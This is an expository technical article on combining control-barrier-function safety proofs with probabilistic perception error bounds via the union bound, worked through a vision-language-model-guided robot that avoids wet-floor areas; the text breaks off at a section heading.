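# Combining probabilistic safety bounds with measurement error: the union bound when perception is only correct with high probability

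## Safety proofs that assume correct perception

A robot or self-driving car that works from camera images usually has a perception module and a control module. The perception module turns sensor data into a description of where the vehicle and obstacles are and which areas are off limits. The control module uses that description to choose a steering command or motor speed. Control theory has several ways to prove that the control module keeps a system safe, but these proofs hold only if the description is accurate. Neural networks now do most perception, and they are right most of the time but come with no proof of correctness. To calculate how safe the whole system is, an engineer has to combine a theorem about control with an error rate for perception to get one probability of failure.

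The running example is a robot from *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which has to work out from its camera where it may not go. The floor around a wet-floor sign may be slippery, so the robot must avoid both the sign and an area around it that has no visible edge. Suppose this area extends two metres from the sign. The robot recognises signs with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The best of the five models compared got 85% of its predictions of unsafe regions right on 100 images, so the robot will sometimes miss a sign.

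A proof about this robot's controller guarantees that the robot stays out of the area, either always or with a stated probability, if the measurement function is valid. The measurement function is what the proof assumes about perception, such as a limit on the error in the sign's reported position or the probability that the detector detects a sign at a given distance. The proof does not cover cases where the measurement function is wrong, and how often they occur is an empirical question.

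### Control barrier functions

One common route to a conditional guarantee is the control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state x that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. For the robot, h can be the distance to the sign minus two metres, in other words the margin left. The state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, f describes how the system moves without any input, and g describes what the input adds. The function h is a control barrier function if at every safe state some input u satisfies

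L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −κ(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, where L_f h is the part due to f and L_g h·u is the part due to the input. On the right, κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but the maximum rate decreases as the margin gets smaller and is zero when the margin is zero.

Ravichandran and colleagues use κ(h) = 0.25h. If the robot drives straight at the sign with speed v, the margin changes at the rate −v, and the condition becomes a speed limit, v ≤ 0.25h. The limit is 1 metre per second when the margin is 4 metres, 0.25 metres per second when it is 1 metre, and zero at the edge. In practice, a filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest command that meets the condition. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues,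 2020) restates a theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the inequality throughout the safe set keeps the system in that set.

The x in the inequality is the true state. Real systems often have only a noisy or estimated state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. If the robot overestimates its margin by half a metre, it slows down exactly as the condition requires but stops half a metre inside the wet area.

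### Allowing for a bounded error

Dean and colleagues repaired this with the measurement-robust control barrier function. The controller sees an estimate x̂, which differs from x by an unknown error, and the designer assumes that the error is never larger than some b. (In the paper b may vary with the measurement.) The input must now satisfy

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − b·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h(x̂)).

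The Lipschitz constants ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the most that L_f h, κ(h) and L_g h can change per unit of change in the state. If the true state is within b of the estimate, the balance there can be worse by no more than the subtracted term, so an input that passes the test with this deduction also passes the original test at the true state. For the robot, only κ(h) varies with position, by 0.25 per metre, so the speed limit becomes v ≤ 0.25(ĥ − b), where ĥ is the estimated margin. If b is half a metre, the robot stops when its estimated margin is half a metre, and its true margin is then between zero and one metre.

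The paper tests the idea on a simulated Segway that must keep its pitch angle within limits. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. The result was the same when a regression model, trained on 800 labelled images, estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. In that test, the largest error on the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not cover the run, although the Segway stayed safe.

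As b grows, fewer inputs pass the robust test, and if b is large enough, none may pass. Dean and colleagues compute how much error is tolerable at each state and use this to guide the collection of training data, sampling more densely where the tolerance is small. A later design by Nanayakkara and colleagues does not require the designer to know the size of the error.

Both methods deal with errors in the state, but a missed sign is a different kind of failure. If the robot places the sign half a metre from its true position, h is somewhat wrong, and a margin can compensate for the error. But h has no wet area in it if the robot does not see the sign, and no reasonable b can compensate for that. Ravichandran and colleagues draw this distinction and use another measurement function, which gives the probability that a new reading detects an unsafe region at a given position relative to the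 robot.

### Why a learned module can rarely promise the bound

The measurement-robust theorem needs an error bound b that holds at every state the system visits. The first methods for obtaining such a bound for a neural network came from work on linear systems. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats a learned perception map as a "virtual sensor" with its own error bound. Close to a training example, the error is at most the error at that example plus a slope times the distance from it, and a second round of sampling estimates the slope. This bound is good only near the training data, so the controller has to keep the system there, which it can do only while the bound holds. The paper shows that this circular argument is valid if the combined effect is a contraction, meaning that each deviation leads to a smaller one. The guarantee still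 assumes that the error varies smoothly, without jumps between the sampled points.

A year later, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) showed that a single jump in the perception map can destabilize a system. Its example is a one-dimensional system that is unstable without control, with a perception map that is perfect on an interval except at one point, where it outputs zero. A suitable reference path leads the system to that point. The wrong output then drives the state out of the interval, and the state grows without limit. The map's average error over the interval is zero, so a low average error does not establish safety here. Dean and colleagues note in the barrier-function paper that machine-learning analyses mostly report averages.

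The number of samples needed for an error bound that holds at every point grows exponentially with the dimension of what the sensor observes. In Dean and Recht's result, the bound on lost performance shrinks with the number of samples T as T^(−1/(p+4)), where p is that dimension. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many samples when the sensor observes a position on a floor (p = 2) and 1,024 times as many when it observes a full position and orientation in space (p = 6). Even then, the error bound holds only with high probability, because it depends on a random training sample.

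Guarantees for nonlinear systems have the same limit. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, note that perception errors can be strongly biased and can depend on the state, unlike the independent noise assumed in control textbooks. The perception module may even be unable to distinguish two different states. Their estimator therefore returns an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, prove that the robot reaches its goal without a collision if certain constants, which they estimate from data, are valid. Their estimation method achieves its stated probability only in the limit of infinitely many samples. They also confine the robot to a "trusted domain" near the data. A simulated car that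 stayed in this domain ended with 0.175 times its initial tracking error on average, compared with about 17 times when the checks were switched off.

A fixed error bound b that holds in the laboratory can also fail in use, because the true error can far exceed b on inputs unlike the training data (Yun and Azizan, 2025). *ATOM-CBF* therefore widens the safety margin whenever a separate score of the network's uncertainty rises. This works only to the extent that the score rises on unfamiliar images, and the paper supports the method with simulations but no theorem.

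### A bound from past errors

If certainty is out of reach, the next best thing is a bound with a known probability of holding. Conformal prediction supplies one from nothing more than a list of past errors, whatever the perception model. Suppose that engineers place the robot at 19 random spots, measure its true distance from the sign each time, and note by how many centimetres the estimate was off. In order of size the errors are

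2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 21, 23, 26, 30, 34, 41, 58.

A new error should exceed the bound with probability at most ε = 0.1. Given n errors, the bound is the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here n = 19, so the bound is the 20 × 0.9 = 18th smallest error, which is 41 centimetres.

If the new error comes from the same conditions as the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among all 20 errors. It is no larger than the 18th smallest old error exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20. This proof requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

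Under this rule, a stricter bound needs more data. With ε = 0.01 and the same 19 errors, the rule selects the 20th smallest error, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs n ≥ (1−ε)/ε, or 99 errors for a 1% failure rate and 999 for 0.1%.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, connect such a bound to a controller. In their example, a robot must reach two places that it knows only through noisy sensors. They record the larger of the two sensor errors in each calibration case, so that one bound covers both sensors, and tighten the planner's tolerance by that bound. The bound was meant to hold 95% of the time. In 500 repetitions, it held 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

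That robot reads its sensors once and then follows a fixed plan. The wet-floor robot takes a new reading every few moments, and the measurement-robust theorem applies only if the error stays below b at every reading. A bound with ε = 0.1 will fail about ten times in a hundred readings, so a guarantee for a whole journey requires calibrating on whole journeys or accounting for the repeated readings in some other way.

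### Three sources of chance

The probability in a conformal bound averages over several things at once, and they behave differently.

One is the draw of the calibration data. The engineers might have picked 19 easy spots by luck. The bound's true coverage is fixed for any one calibration set, but it may be above or below 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that coverage follows a beta distribution over possible sets. With 19 errors, about two sets in five yield less than 90% coverage, and one in twelve yields less than 80%. With 1,000 errors, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. An engineer who wants protection against an unlucky set can take a higher quantile. Lindemann and colleagues give a version that raises the level from 1−ε to 1−ε+√(ln(1/α)/(2n)), so that the bound has coverage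 of at least 1−ε with probability at least 1−α over the calibration draw. For α = 0.05 and 1,000 errors, the bound becomes the 940th smallest error instead of the 901st. With only 19 errors, this version yields no finite bound.

Another source of randomness is the environment, since the robot may end up in a building with dim corridors or an unusual kind of sign. A method with 90% coverage could be right every time in nine buildings out of ten and wrong every time in the tenth. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with two groups of people, and add that coverage cannot in general be guaranteed for each individual input.

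Detection may also vary between readings within one building, with the detector missing the sign in one frame and catching it in the next. How much a second look helps depends on whether the misses vary by reading or by building. Take a detector that finds the sign 85% of the time. If every reading is an independent trial, the probability of ten misses in a row is about six in a billion. If instead the detector always works in 85% of buildings and never in the rest, the probability is 15%, however many readings the robot takes. Both detectors would score 85% on a set of test images. Ravichandran and colleagues expect a region that is hard to detect now to be hard to detect a moment later, and they set aside a separate share of the risk for contexts where the detector is unreliable.

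Papers in this field use the same Greek letters for different things, so each source's symbols appear here in translation:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sources |
|---|---|---|
| δ | total risk: bound on the probability that the whole system becomes unsafe | δ in Ravichandran and colleagues |
| η | control risk: probability of becoming unsafe although the measurement function is valid | δ − γ in Ravichandran and colleagues |
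| γ | measurement risk: probability that the measurement function is not valid where the system is used | γ in Ravichandran and colleagues |
| α | calibration risk: probability, over the draw of the calibration data, that an estimated error bound is itself wrong | β in Lindemann and colleagues; δ in Dean and Recht |
| ε | probability that one new error exceeds a conformal bound | δ in Lindemann and colleagues; α in Angelopoulos and Bates |

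For a measurement-robust barrier function, η is zero because the system cannot become unsafe while the error stays below b, so all the risk lies in γ. A robot that depends on detecting signs has both risks, since the figure for its detection probability can be wrong, and even if the figure is correct, the robot can miss several signs in a row by chance. The union bound combines the two risks as δ = η + γ.

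## Adding the failure probabilities

Let U be the event that the robot enters the wet area at some point on its journey, and V the event that the measurement function is valid in the building where it drives. The robot can enter the wet area either with a valid measurement function or with an invalid one, so

P(U) = P(U and V) + P(U and not V).

The control proof limits the first term to η. It gives no limit for the second term, because it starts from a valid measurement function. But that term cannot exceed the probability that the measurement function is invalid, which is at most γ. Therefore

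P(U) ≤ P(U and V) + P(not V) ≤ η + γ = δ.

If η and γ are both 0.05, the robot stays out of the wet area with probability at least 0.9. This follows from the union bound, or Boole's inequality, which holds however the two failures depend on each other. The bound also lets engineers work separately. A team that replaces the detector has to find a new γ, but it can keep the control proof as long as the measurement function stays the same.

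The bound counts every journey with an invalid measurement function as a failure, which is pessimistic. The robot may see the sign anyway, or its route may not pass the sign. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) avoids this pessimism by giving the driving policy two failure rates, one for hazards that perception detects correctly and on time and another, at least as high, for hazards that it misses. When perception failed at rates between one in a million and one in ten thousand, the policy's failure rate after a correct detection had by far the largest effect on safety. If an engineer knew that only a fraction r of journeys with an invalid measurement function end in failure, they could replace γ with rγ. But finding r requires studying how the controller behaves when the measurement function is invalid, which its safety proof does not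 cover.

### Conditional guarantees and reused data

Some control theorems limit the conditional probability P(U | V), meaning the share of journeys that end badly among those with a valid measurement function. Let g be the true probability that the function is invalid. Then

P(U) ≤ (1 − g)η + g = η + g(1 − η).

The right side grows with g, and g is at most γ, so P(U) ≤ (1 − γ)η + γ. For two risks of 0.05, this gives 0.0975, while the plain sum gives 0.10. The difference is the product ηγ, which is so small that authors often ignore it. Ravichandran and colleagues use the plain sum, although their control risk is conditional in this way.

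Both versions need a proof that holds for one fixed measurement function, so the bound can fail if software fits the function to data that the controller also uses. Suppose there are 20 candidate functions, and the control guarantee for each fails on 5% of the possible sequences of camera readings. If the engineers choose a candidate in advance, the control risk is 5%. In the worst case, the 20 sets of bad sequences do not overlap, so together they cover every possible sequence. Software that chooses a candidate after looking at the readings that steer the robot could then always pick one whose guarantee fails on those readings. The robot could fail on every journey, even though the theorem for each fixed function is true.

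The simplest remedy is to fit the function to separate data, independent of anything the controller will encounter. Given those data, the function is fixed and the theorem applies with risk η. This holds for every possible data set, so it also holds on average. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, takes the same precaution one stage earlier, by fitting a prediction model to data independent of the calibration data that set its error margin. If the data cannot be separate, the theorem has to hold for all candidate functions at once. With 20 candidates, a union bound would keep the total risk at 5% by limiting each candidate's risk to 0.25%.

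### How much the failures overlap

The cost of using the sum depends on how often the two failures happen together. Let A be the unlucky event that the control proof allows for, such as the robot missing the sign many times in a row, and let B be the event that the measurement function is invalid. The robot is safe unless A or B happens, and

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The overlap P(A and B) is largest when the less likely event happens only together with the other one, and it is zero when the two never coincide. This gives a lower and an upper limit:

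max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

| How the failures are related | Probability of at least one | Both 0.05 | Both 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | the larger of the two | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| They are independent | η + γ − ηγ | 0.0975 | 0.001999 |
| They never coincide | η + γ | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Any of these could happen to the wet-floor robot. Bad lighting might both invalidate the measurement function and cause the run of misses, and then the failures would coincide. Or the function might be invalid only in dim buildings, where the robot drives so slowly that it always gets a good look at the sign eventually. Long runs of misses would then happen only in bright buildings, and the failures would never coincide.

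For small risks, the failure probability under independence is very close to the worst case. Proving that the two failures are independent would lower the bound only from 10% to 9.75%, and wrongly assuming independence might make the reported bound too low. The bound falls to 5% only if the failures always occur together, and claiming this requires evidence that they do.

The conditional guarantee gives the same figure as independent failures, without assuming independence, because a limit on P(A | V) already rules out the worst case. If A had probability 0.05 and happened only when the measurement function was valid, its conditional probability would be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which is over the limit.

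No formula that uses only the individual probabilities can improve on the sum. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) restates the classical result that, for any number of possible failures, some form of dependence between them makes the probability of at least one failure equal to the sum, or to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. A better bound therefore needs information about how the failures are related.

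### From two events to many

A real system can fail in more than two ways, since it may use several detectors, face several obstacles, and run for thousands of time steps. The table shows how the failure probabilities add up when each one is 0.01.

| Number of events | All coincide | Independent | Sum, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.395 | 0.50 |
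| 100 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.866 | 1 |

With 100 events of probability 1/100 each, the union bound is 1 and therefore useless, although independent events would still leave a 37% chance that nothing goes wrong. For n independent events of probability 1/n, the chance of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as n grows, while the sum is always 1. The ratio of the sum to that chance approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. By a theorem that *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) restates for a wider class of functions, the sum, capped at 1, never exceeds the probability under independence by a larger factor. If the failures coincide, the capped sum can be too high by a factor as large as the number of events.

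Even if every pair of events is independent, three or more events can still be dependent, which limits how far the bound can be lowered. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that the capped sum is at most 4/3 of the best possible bound in this case, so the reduction is at most a quarter. It is exactly a quarter when, for example, one event has probability 0.5 and the probabilities of the others add up to 0.5, because the sum is then 1 and the best bound is 0.75.

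The sum of failure probabilities grows quickly when decisions are repeated. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), a controller plans repeatedly with 90% confidence in each plan, so the sum reaches 1 at the tenth plan and the bound guarantees nothing. Successive plans cover overlapping stretches of time, so their failures are related, but the sum does not account for this.

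*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) worked out when the sum is nearly exact. The robot knows the positions and shapes of n obstacles only roughly. Each obstacle is given a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − εᵢ. If the space the robot sweeps through touches none of the shadows, the robot can hit an obstacle only if that obstacle sticks out of its shadow. The probability of a collision is therefore at most the sum of the εᵢ, however long the path is.

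They then suppose that the n shadows fail independently, each with probability at most ε. If N shadows fail at once, the sum counts this outcome N times instead of once. The excess, N − 1, is never more than the number of pairs among the N failures. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of obstacles, and both shadows in a pair fail with probability at most ε², so the sum is too high by at most

n(n − 1)ε²/2.

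This excess stays below a chosen amount d if ε ≤ √(2d)/n. The paper states the condition as ε = O(√d/n). Its printed proof gives a constant of at least 1/√2, but the argument needs one of at most √2. For 10 obstacles with ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.01 and the excess is at most 0.000045. For 100 obstacles with the same ε, the sum is 0.1 and the excess is at most 0.005.

The same argument works when the obstacles have different probabilities, and the excess is at most half the square of the sum. This limit depends on the number of events only through their total probability. If the probabilities of independent failures add up to 0.1, the true risk is at least 0.095. Independence is doubtful for obstacles seen by one camera, since a badly mounted camera would shift all their measured positions together. The sum is still a valid bound without independence, but it may be far too high.

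### Dividing a risk budget

Engineers often use the union bound in reverse, dividing the total risk they can accept among the parts of the system so that the shares add up to no more than the total. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to simplify planning under random disturbances. A requirement that all constraints hold together with high probability is hard to compute with, so the method replaces it with a separate requirement for each constraint, with its own share of the risk.

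*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) divides a failure budget among the systems of a self-driving car. Its target, derived from aviation, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. Police records show about one fatal crash for every 172 reported crashes, and the paper cautiously assumes that one failure in a hundred is fatal, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. It splits these equally between the vehicle's hardware and the "virtual driver", the system that perceives, plans and steers. Within the virtual driver, localization, which works out where the car is, gets 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. Its share has to be small because a position error carries through to planning and then to control.

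The paper divides the budget partly according to what seemed achievable. From US crash statistics for 2010 to 2015, it estimates that vehicle hardware caused about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, nearly four times hardware's share of the budget. The shares also depend on the assumption that one failure in a hundred is fatal. If every failure were fatal, as in the plain union bound, each share would have to be a hundred times smaller.

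Equal shares are common because they are easy to compute. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that optimizing the shares usually makes the problem intractable, and that the resulting constraints tend to be quite conservative even with the best shares. But the choice of shares can determine whether a proof succeeds. In one of Axelrod and colleagues' examples, no equal division could certify a particular path as safe, but their algorithm certified it with unequal shares. The algorithm enlarges each obstacle's shadow separately until it almost touches the path. An obstacle far from the path gets a huge shadow and uses almost none of the allowed failure probability, which leaves more for the obstacles close by.

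Calafiore shows what a change of shares does to a controller's behaviour. His controller predicts a system's output four steps ahead and chooses the largest constant input that keeps the output below a limit, with a safety margin at each step. The margins come from 120 calibration runs. He divided a total risk of 0.22 in three ways and repeated the experiment with 1,000 calibration sets:

| Risk allowed at steps 1 to 4 | Average input chosen | Average probability of exceeding the limit |
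|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| 0.055 at every step | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.237 | 0.25% |

All three divisions give the same bound on the total failure probability, but the last one reduced the controller's input by about a third compared with the first. The output climbs towards the limit over the four steps, so a strict margin at the end restricts the controller most.

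A budget also has to cover risks that the robot has already taken. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that follows a path with a collision probability of 0.3. Once it gets past the first obstacle, where most of the danger was, it stops counting that risk and switches to a shorter path whose remaining risk is again 0.3. Its current plan is always within the limit of 0.3, but the probability of a collision at some point is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. To prevent this, their online algorithm adds the risk taken so far to the risk of the remaining plan and compares the total with the budget.

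### Bounds that hold only with high probability

So far γ has been a known number, but in practice engineers estimate it from data, and the estimate can be wrong. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed including a learned classifier's error bound in the calculation of a whole system's hazard probability, but they did not work through an example. Such error bounds usually have the same form as the stricter conformal bound of Lindemann and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the failure probability is at most ε.

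The same split as before turns the two numbers into one. Let F be the event that a new case is a failure, and G the event that the data were good, meaning that the failure probability really is at most ε. Then

P(F) ≤ P(F and G) + P(not G) ≤ ε + α.

For the conformal bound from 1,000 calibration errors, which was the 940th smallest error for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, adding ε and α gives a failure probability of at most 0.15. Counting ranks, as with the 19 errors, gives at most 61/1,001, or about 0.061, for the same bound. The sum is much higher because it counts every unlucky calibration set as a certain failure, even though most unlucky sets give a failure rate only slightly above 10%.

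At the customary 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so a single bound obtained in this way cannot fall below 5%, however small ε is. Choosing a smaller α increases the error bound only slightly. In the same example, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.001 moves the error bound from the 940th to the 960th smallest error and lowers ε + α from 0.15 to 0.101.

Estimating γ adds a third term to the robot's total risk, so δ = η + γ + α. This term is easy to forget. Ravichandran and colleagues base their measurement function on a high-probability lower bound for the detection rate, but do not add the probability that this bound is wrong.

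A single number is easy to compare with a safety target, but it may not show how failures are distributed. Suppose a company calibrates a detector once, with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, and installs it in 1,000 robots that make one journey each. The combined bound of 0.051 allows an average of 51 failures. But there is a 95% chance that the expected number of failures is at most one, and a 5% chance that the calibration data are bad, in which case any number of robots could fail. A fleet operator therefore needs to know both ε and α.

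Calafiore shows that when a system depends on several such statements, their ε's add up and so do their α's, without assuming independence. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) similarly adds the probabilities that individual intervals are wrong in a table of perception probabilities, which has one interval for each combination of true state and perception output. It notes that a confidence region built for the whole table at once could be tighter.

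Calafiore's four-step experiment shows where the slack in such a bound comes from. With equal shares, the certificate limits the risk of an error outside the margins at any of the four steps to at most 0.22, with about 91% confidence. The average risk over the 1,000 calibration sets was 0.061. Most of the gap comes from requiring high confidence with just 120 calibration runs. By Calafiore's formula for the expected risk at each step, the four risks add up to 10/121 on average, or 0.083. The confidence requirement therefore accounts for the difference between 0.22 and 0.083, and adding the risks as if errors at different steps never coincided accounts for the difference between 0.083 and 0.061. Assuming independence between the steps would have lowered the bound only to 0.203. More calibration data would have tightened the bound more than a better way of adding the risks.

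### A chain of several guarantees

Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, connect several statements of this kind. They test on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven rotating arm has to keep upright. Before each trial, the experimenters attach one of two weights to the pole or leave it bare. The controller has to work out which of these three "contexts" it is in. A learning algorithm called SafeOpt then tries new controller settings to find the best one without letting the pole fall. If SafeOpt has the right context, a trial is safe with probability at least 1 − η.

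The software can find the context in two ways. The reliable way is an identification experiment, in which a controller already known to be safe shakes the pendulum and the software compares the motion with recordings from earlier contexts. This gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ρ, but it takes time and wears out the hardware. The faster way is a classifier that recognises the weight from a camera image, trained on images labelled by the identification experiments. For each context, the classifier gives an estimated probability and a bound on the estimate's error, which holds with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − ρ). The software accepts the classifier's answer only if the estimate minus the error bound is above a threshold q. Otherwise it runs an identification experiment.

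After an identification experiment, a trial is safe with probability at least (1 − η)(1 − ρ). When the software relies on the classifier, the guarantee is

(1 − η) · q · (1 − α) · (1 − ρ).

Suppose that η, α and ρ are each 0.01 and that q is 0.8, the value in the paper's simulation. The product 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8 is about 0.776. The four failure probabilities add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.23, so the union bound guarantees safety with probability at least 0.77.

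Most of this multiplication does not need independence. The probability of a safe trial is at least the probability of having the right context times the probability of safety given the right context, regardless of dependence. The exception is the factor (1 − α)(1 − ρ), where the paper multiplies the probabilities of two error limits that must both hold, without arguing that they are independent. Independence is not obvious, because the classifier learns from the labels that identification produces. The union bound does not require independence and gives 1 − α − ρ, which is 0.98 instead of 0.9801.

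Nearly all the risk comes from the threshold. Raising q to 0.95 would increase the product from 0.776 to 0.922, but the classifier would pass the test less often, so the pendulum would need more identification experiments. In the simulation, an identification experiment took as long as a learning trial, so running one before every trial doubled the total time. Baumann and Schön also tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 with five contexts, some of them hard to tell apart. Higher thresholds led to fewer wrong classifications but also fewer classifications overall.

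The method failed much less often on the pendulum than the guarantee allows. In 1,000 simulated trials, it had no failures, while SafeOpt without any information about the context had 55. On the real pendulum, the pole never fell. The theorem limits the risk of a single trial, so adding up that limit over 1,000 trials would give no useful bound.

ρ is the least certain number in the chain. According to the paper's appendix, the software would need around 350,000 data points to guarantee that it can tell the bare pole from the pole with one of the weights, but the experiments used only 2,500. The software identified the context correctly every time in the experiments on the real pendulum, but for that pair of contexts, ρ is supported by these results rather than by a proof.

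## A complete certificate for a robot guided by a vision-language model

Baumann and Schön's theorem bounds the risk of a single trial. Ravichandran and colleagues aim for one bound on the risk over a robot's whole journey, however long it lasts. Their system, CORE, published in February 2026, combines a vision-language model, a control barrier function and a union bound.

### From camera image to motor command

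CORE starts with no map and no list of hazards. Every few seconds, a vision-language model (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) receives the current camera image and a prompt that explains how to reason about danger. It returns a short justification, a list of object classes, and a list of safe and unsafe regions. It describes the regions with four operators:

| Operator | Region | Typical use |
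|---|---|---|
| ON | the pixels of a surface | a pavement is safe, grass is not |
| NEAR | the pixels of an object | any solid obstacle |
| AROUND | the object's pixels plus a border | a wet-floor sign, a forklift, a person |
| BETWEEN | the area spanned by several objects | a line of traffic cones |

A segmentation network, SAM3, then finds the pixels that belong to each class. For AROUND, the software widens the object's outline with a 50-pixel kernel, and for BETWEEN it takes the convex hull of the objects. It then uses depth measurements to convert the pixels into positions on a grid map with 20-centimetre cells. The added border for AROUND has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers less floor when the sign is close than when it is far away.

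The last stage builds a barrier function from the map and corrects the planner's commands with the rule κ(h) = 0.25h. On average, the language model takes 4.4 seconds, placing regions takes 0.75 seconds and correcting a command takes 0.04 seconds. The controller therefore acts many times on each version of the map, and the proof treats perception and control as a slow loop and a fast loop that can be analysed separately.

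The barrier function keeps the robot out of regions on the map. The rest of the certificate deals with regions the robot has not yet detected.

### Detection probability and distance

CORE's measurement function m(r) is a lower bound on the probability that one new reading detects an unsafe region at distance r. It decreases with distance, lies strictly between 0 and 1 within a sensing radius D, and is zero at D and beyond. These conditions are mild because an engineer can always lower m until it meets them.

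Ravichandran and colleagues allow m to be invalid in a fraction γ of the contexts the robot will encounter. In all other contexts, the true detection probability must be at least m(r). They allow these exceptions because a function that held in every possible context would be useless, since the detection probability may be close to zero in a very dark corridor. They also propose choosing a lower m to allow for correlation between successive readings.

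From here on, r is the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that it has not detected. The proof follows the quantity

X = c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. X grows as the robot gets closer to the undetected region, and ℓ keeps it finite at r = 0. With the values in the paper's certificate, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, X is 0.24 at four metres, 1 at 0.9 metres and 10 on entry. The robot stays out of undetected regions as long as X never reaches its maximum, c/ℓ.

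Taking more readings lowers the expected value of X. If k readings find nothing, a nearby region becomes less likely relative to a distant one, because the readings would probably have detected it. Each distance r gets the weight (1 − m(r))ᵏ, and the weights are rescaled to form a probability distribution. The expected value of X provably cannot increase with k, and how much it decreases depends on how steeply m falls with distance. If m were the same at every distance up to D, further readings would shrink all weights by the same factor and leave the expected value unchanged.

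### Ville's inequality and the theorem

The theorem requires the robot to start at a distance R > 0 from any unsafe region and to take enough readings to satisfy, at every time t,

E[X_t] ≤ c(δ − γ)/ℓ.

Under the certificate, the probability of ever entering an unsafe region is at most δ. The constant c appears on both sides and cancels, so only ℓ matters. The control risk is η = δ − γ.

For any single moment, the conclusion follows from Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level λ with probability at most μ/λ. Here the mean is at most ηc/ℓ and the level is c/ℓ, so the probability of being in an unsafe region is at most η. But small risks at each moment can add up to a large risk over a whole journey.

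Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to a whole run, provided that the process is a supermartingale. This means that, given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value is never higher than the current one:

E[X_{t+1} | history up to t] ≤ X_t.

A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game behaves like this. For a non-negative supermartingale, Ville's inequality states that

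P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ X₀/λ.

To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 euro and stops on reaching 10. No stopping rule can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1 euro. If the gambler reached 10 euros with probability above 10%, the expected wealth would exceed 1 euro, so the chance is at most 10% however long the game lasts.

The proof follows a technique from Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. They consider a system with random disturbances whose expected margin after each step is at least a times the current margin, for some a below 1. The margin h is in general not a supermartingale, and neither is its distance from its maximum M, so they rescale and shift it until it is one. If the margin starts at h₀, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

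1 − (h₀/M)·aᴷ.

For a system that starts at 95% of its maximum margin with a = 0.999, this bound is 5.9% for 10 steps, 14% for 100 and 65% for 1,000. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) likewise describes the standard bound from Ville's inequality as approaching 1 over time. This is unavoidable with unbounded disturbances, because one will eventually be large enough to push the system out of any bounded set.

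CORE's theorem, by contrast, does not depend on the number of steps. Its proof uses Ville's inequality to limit the risk to η = δ − γ in contexts where m is valid, and the union bound then adds γ for contexts where m is not valid.

### Why a low expected value at each step is not enough

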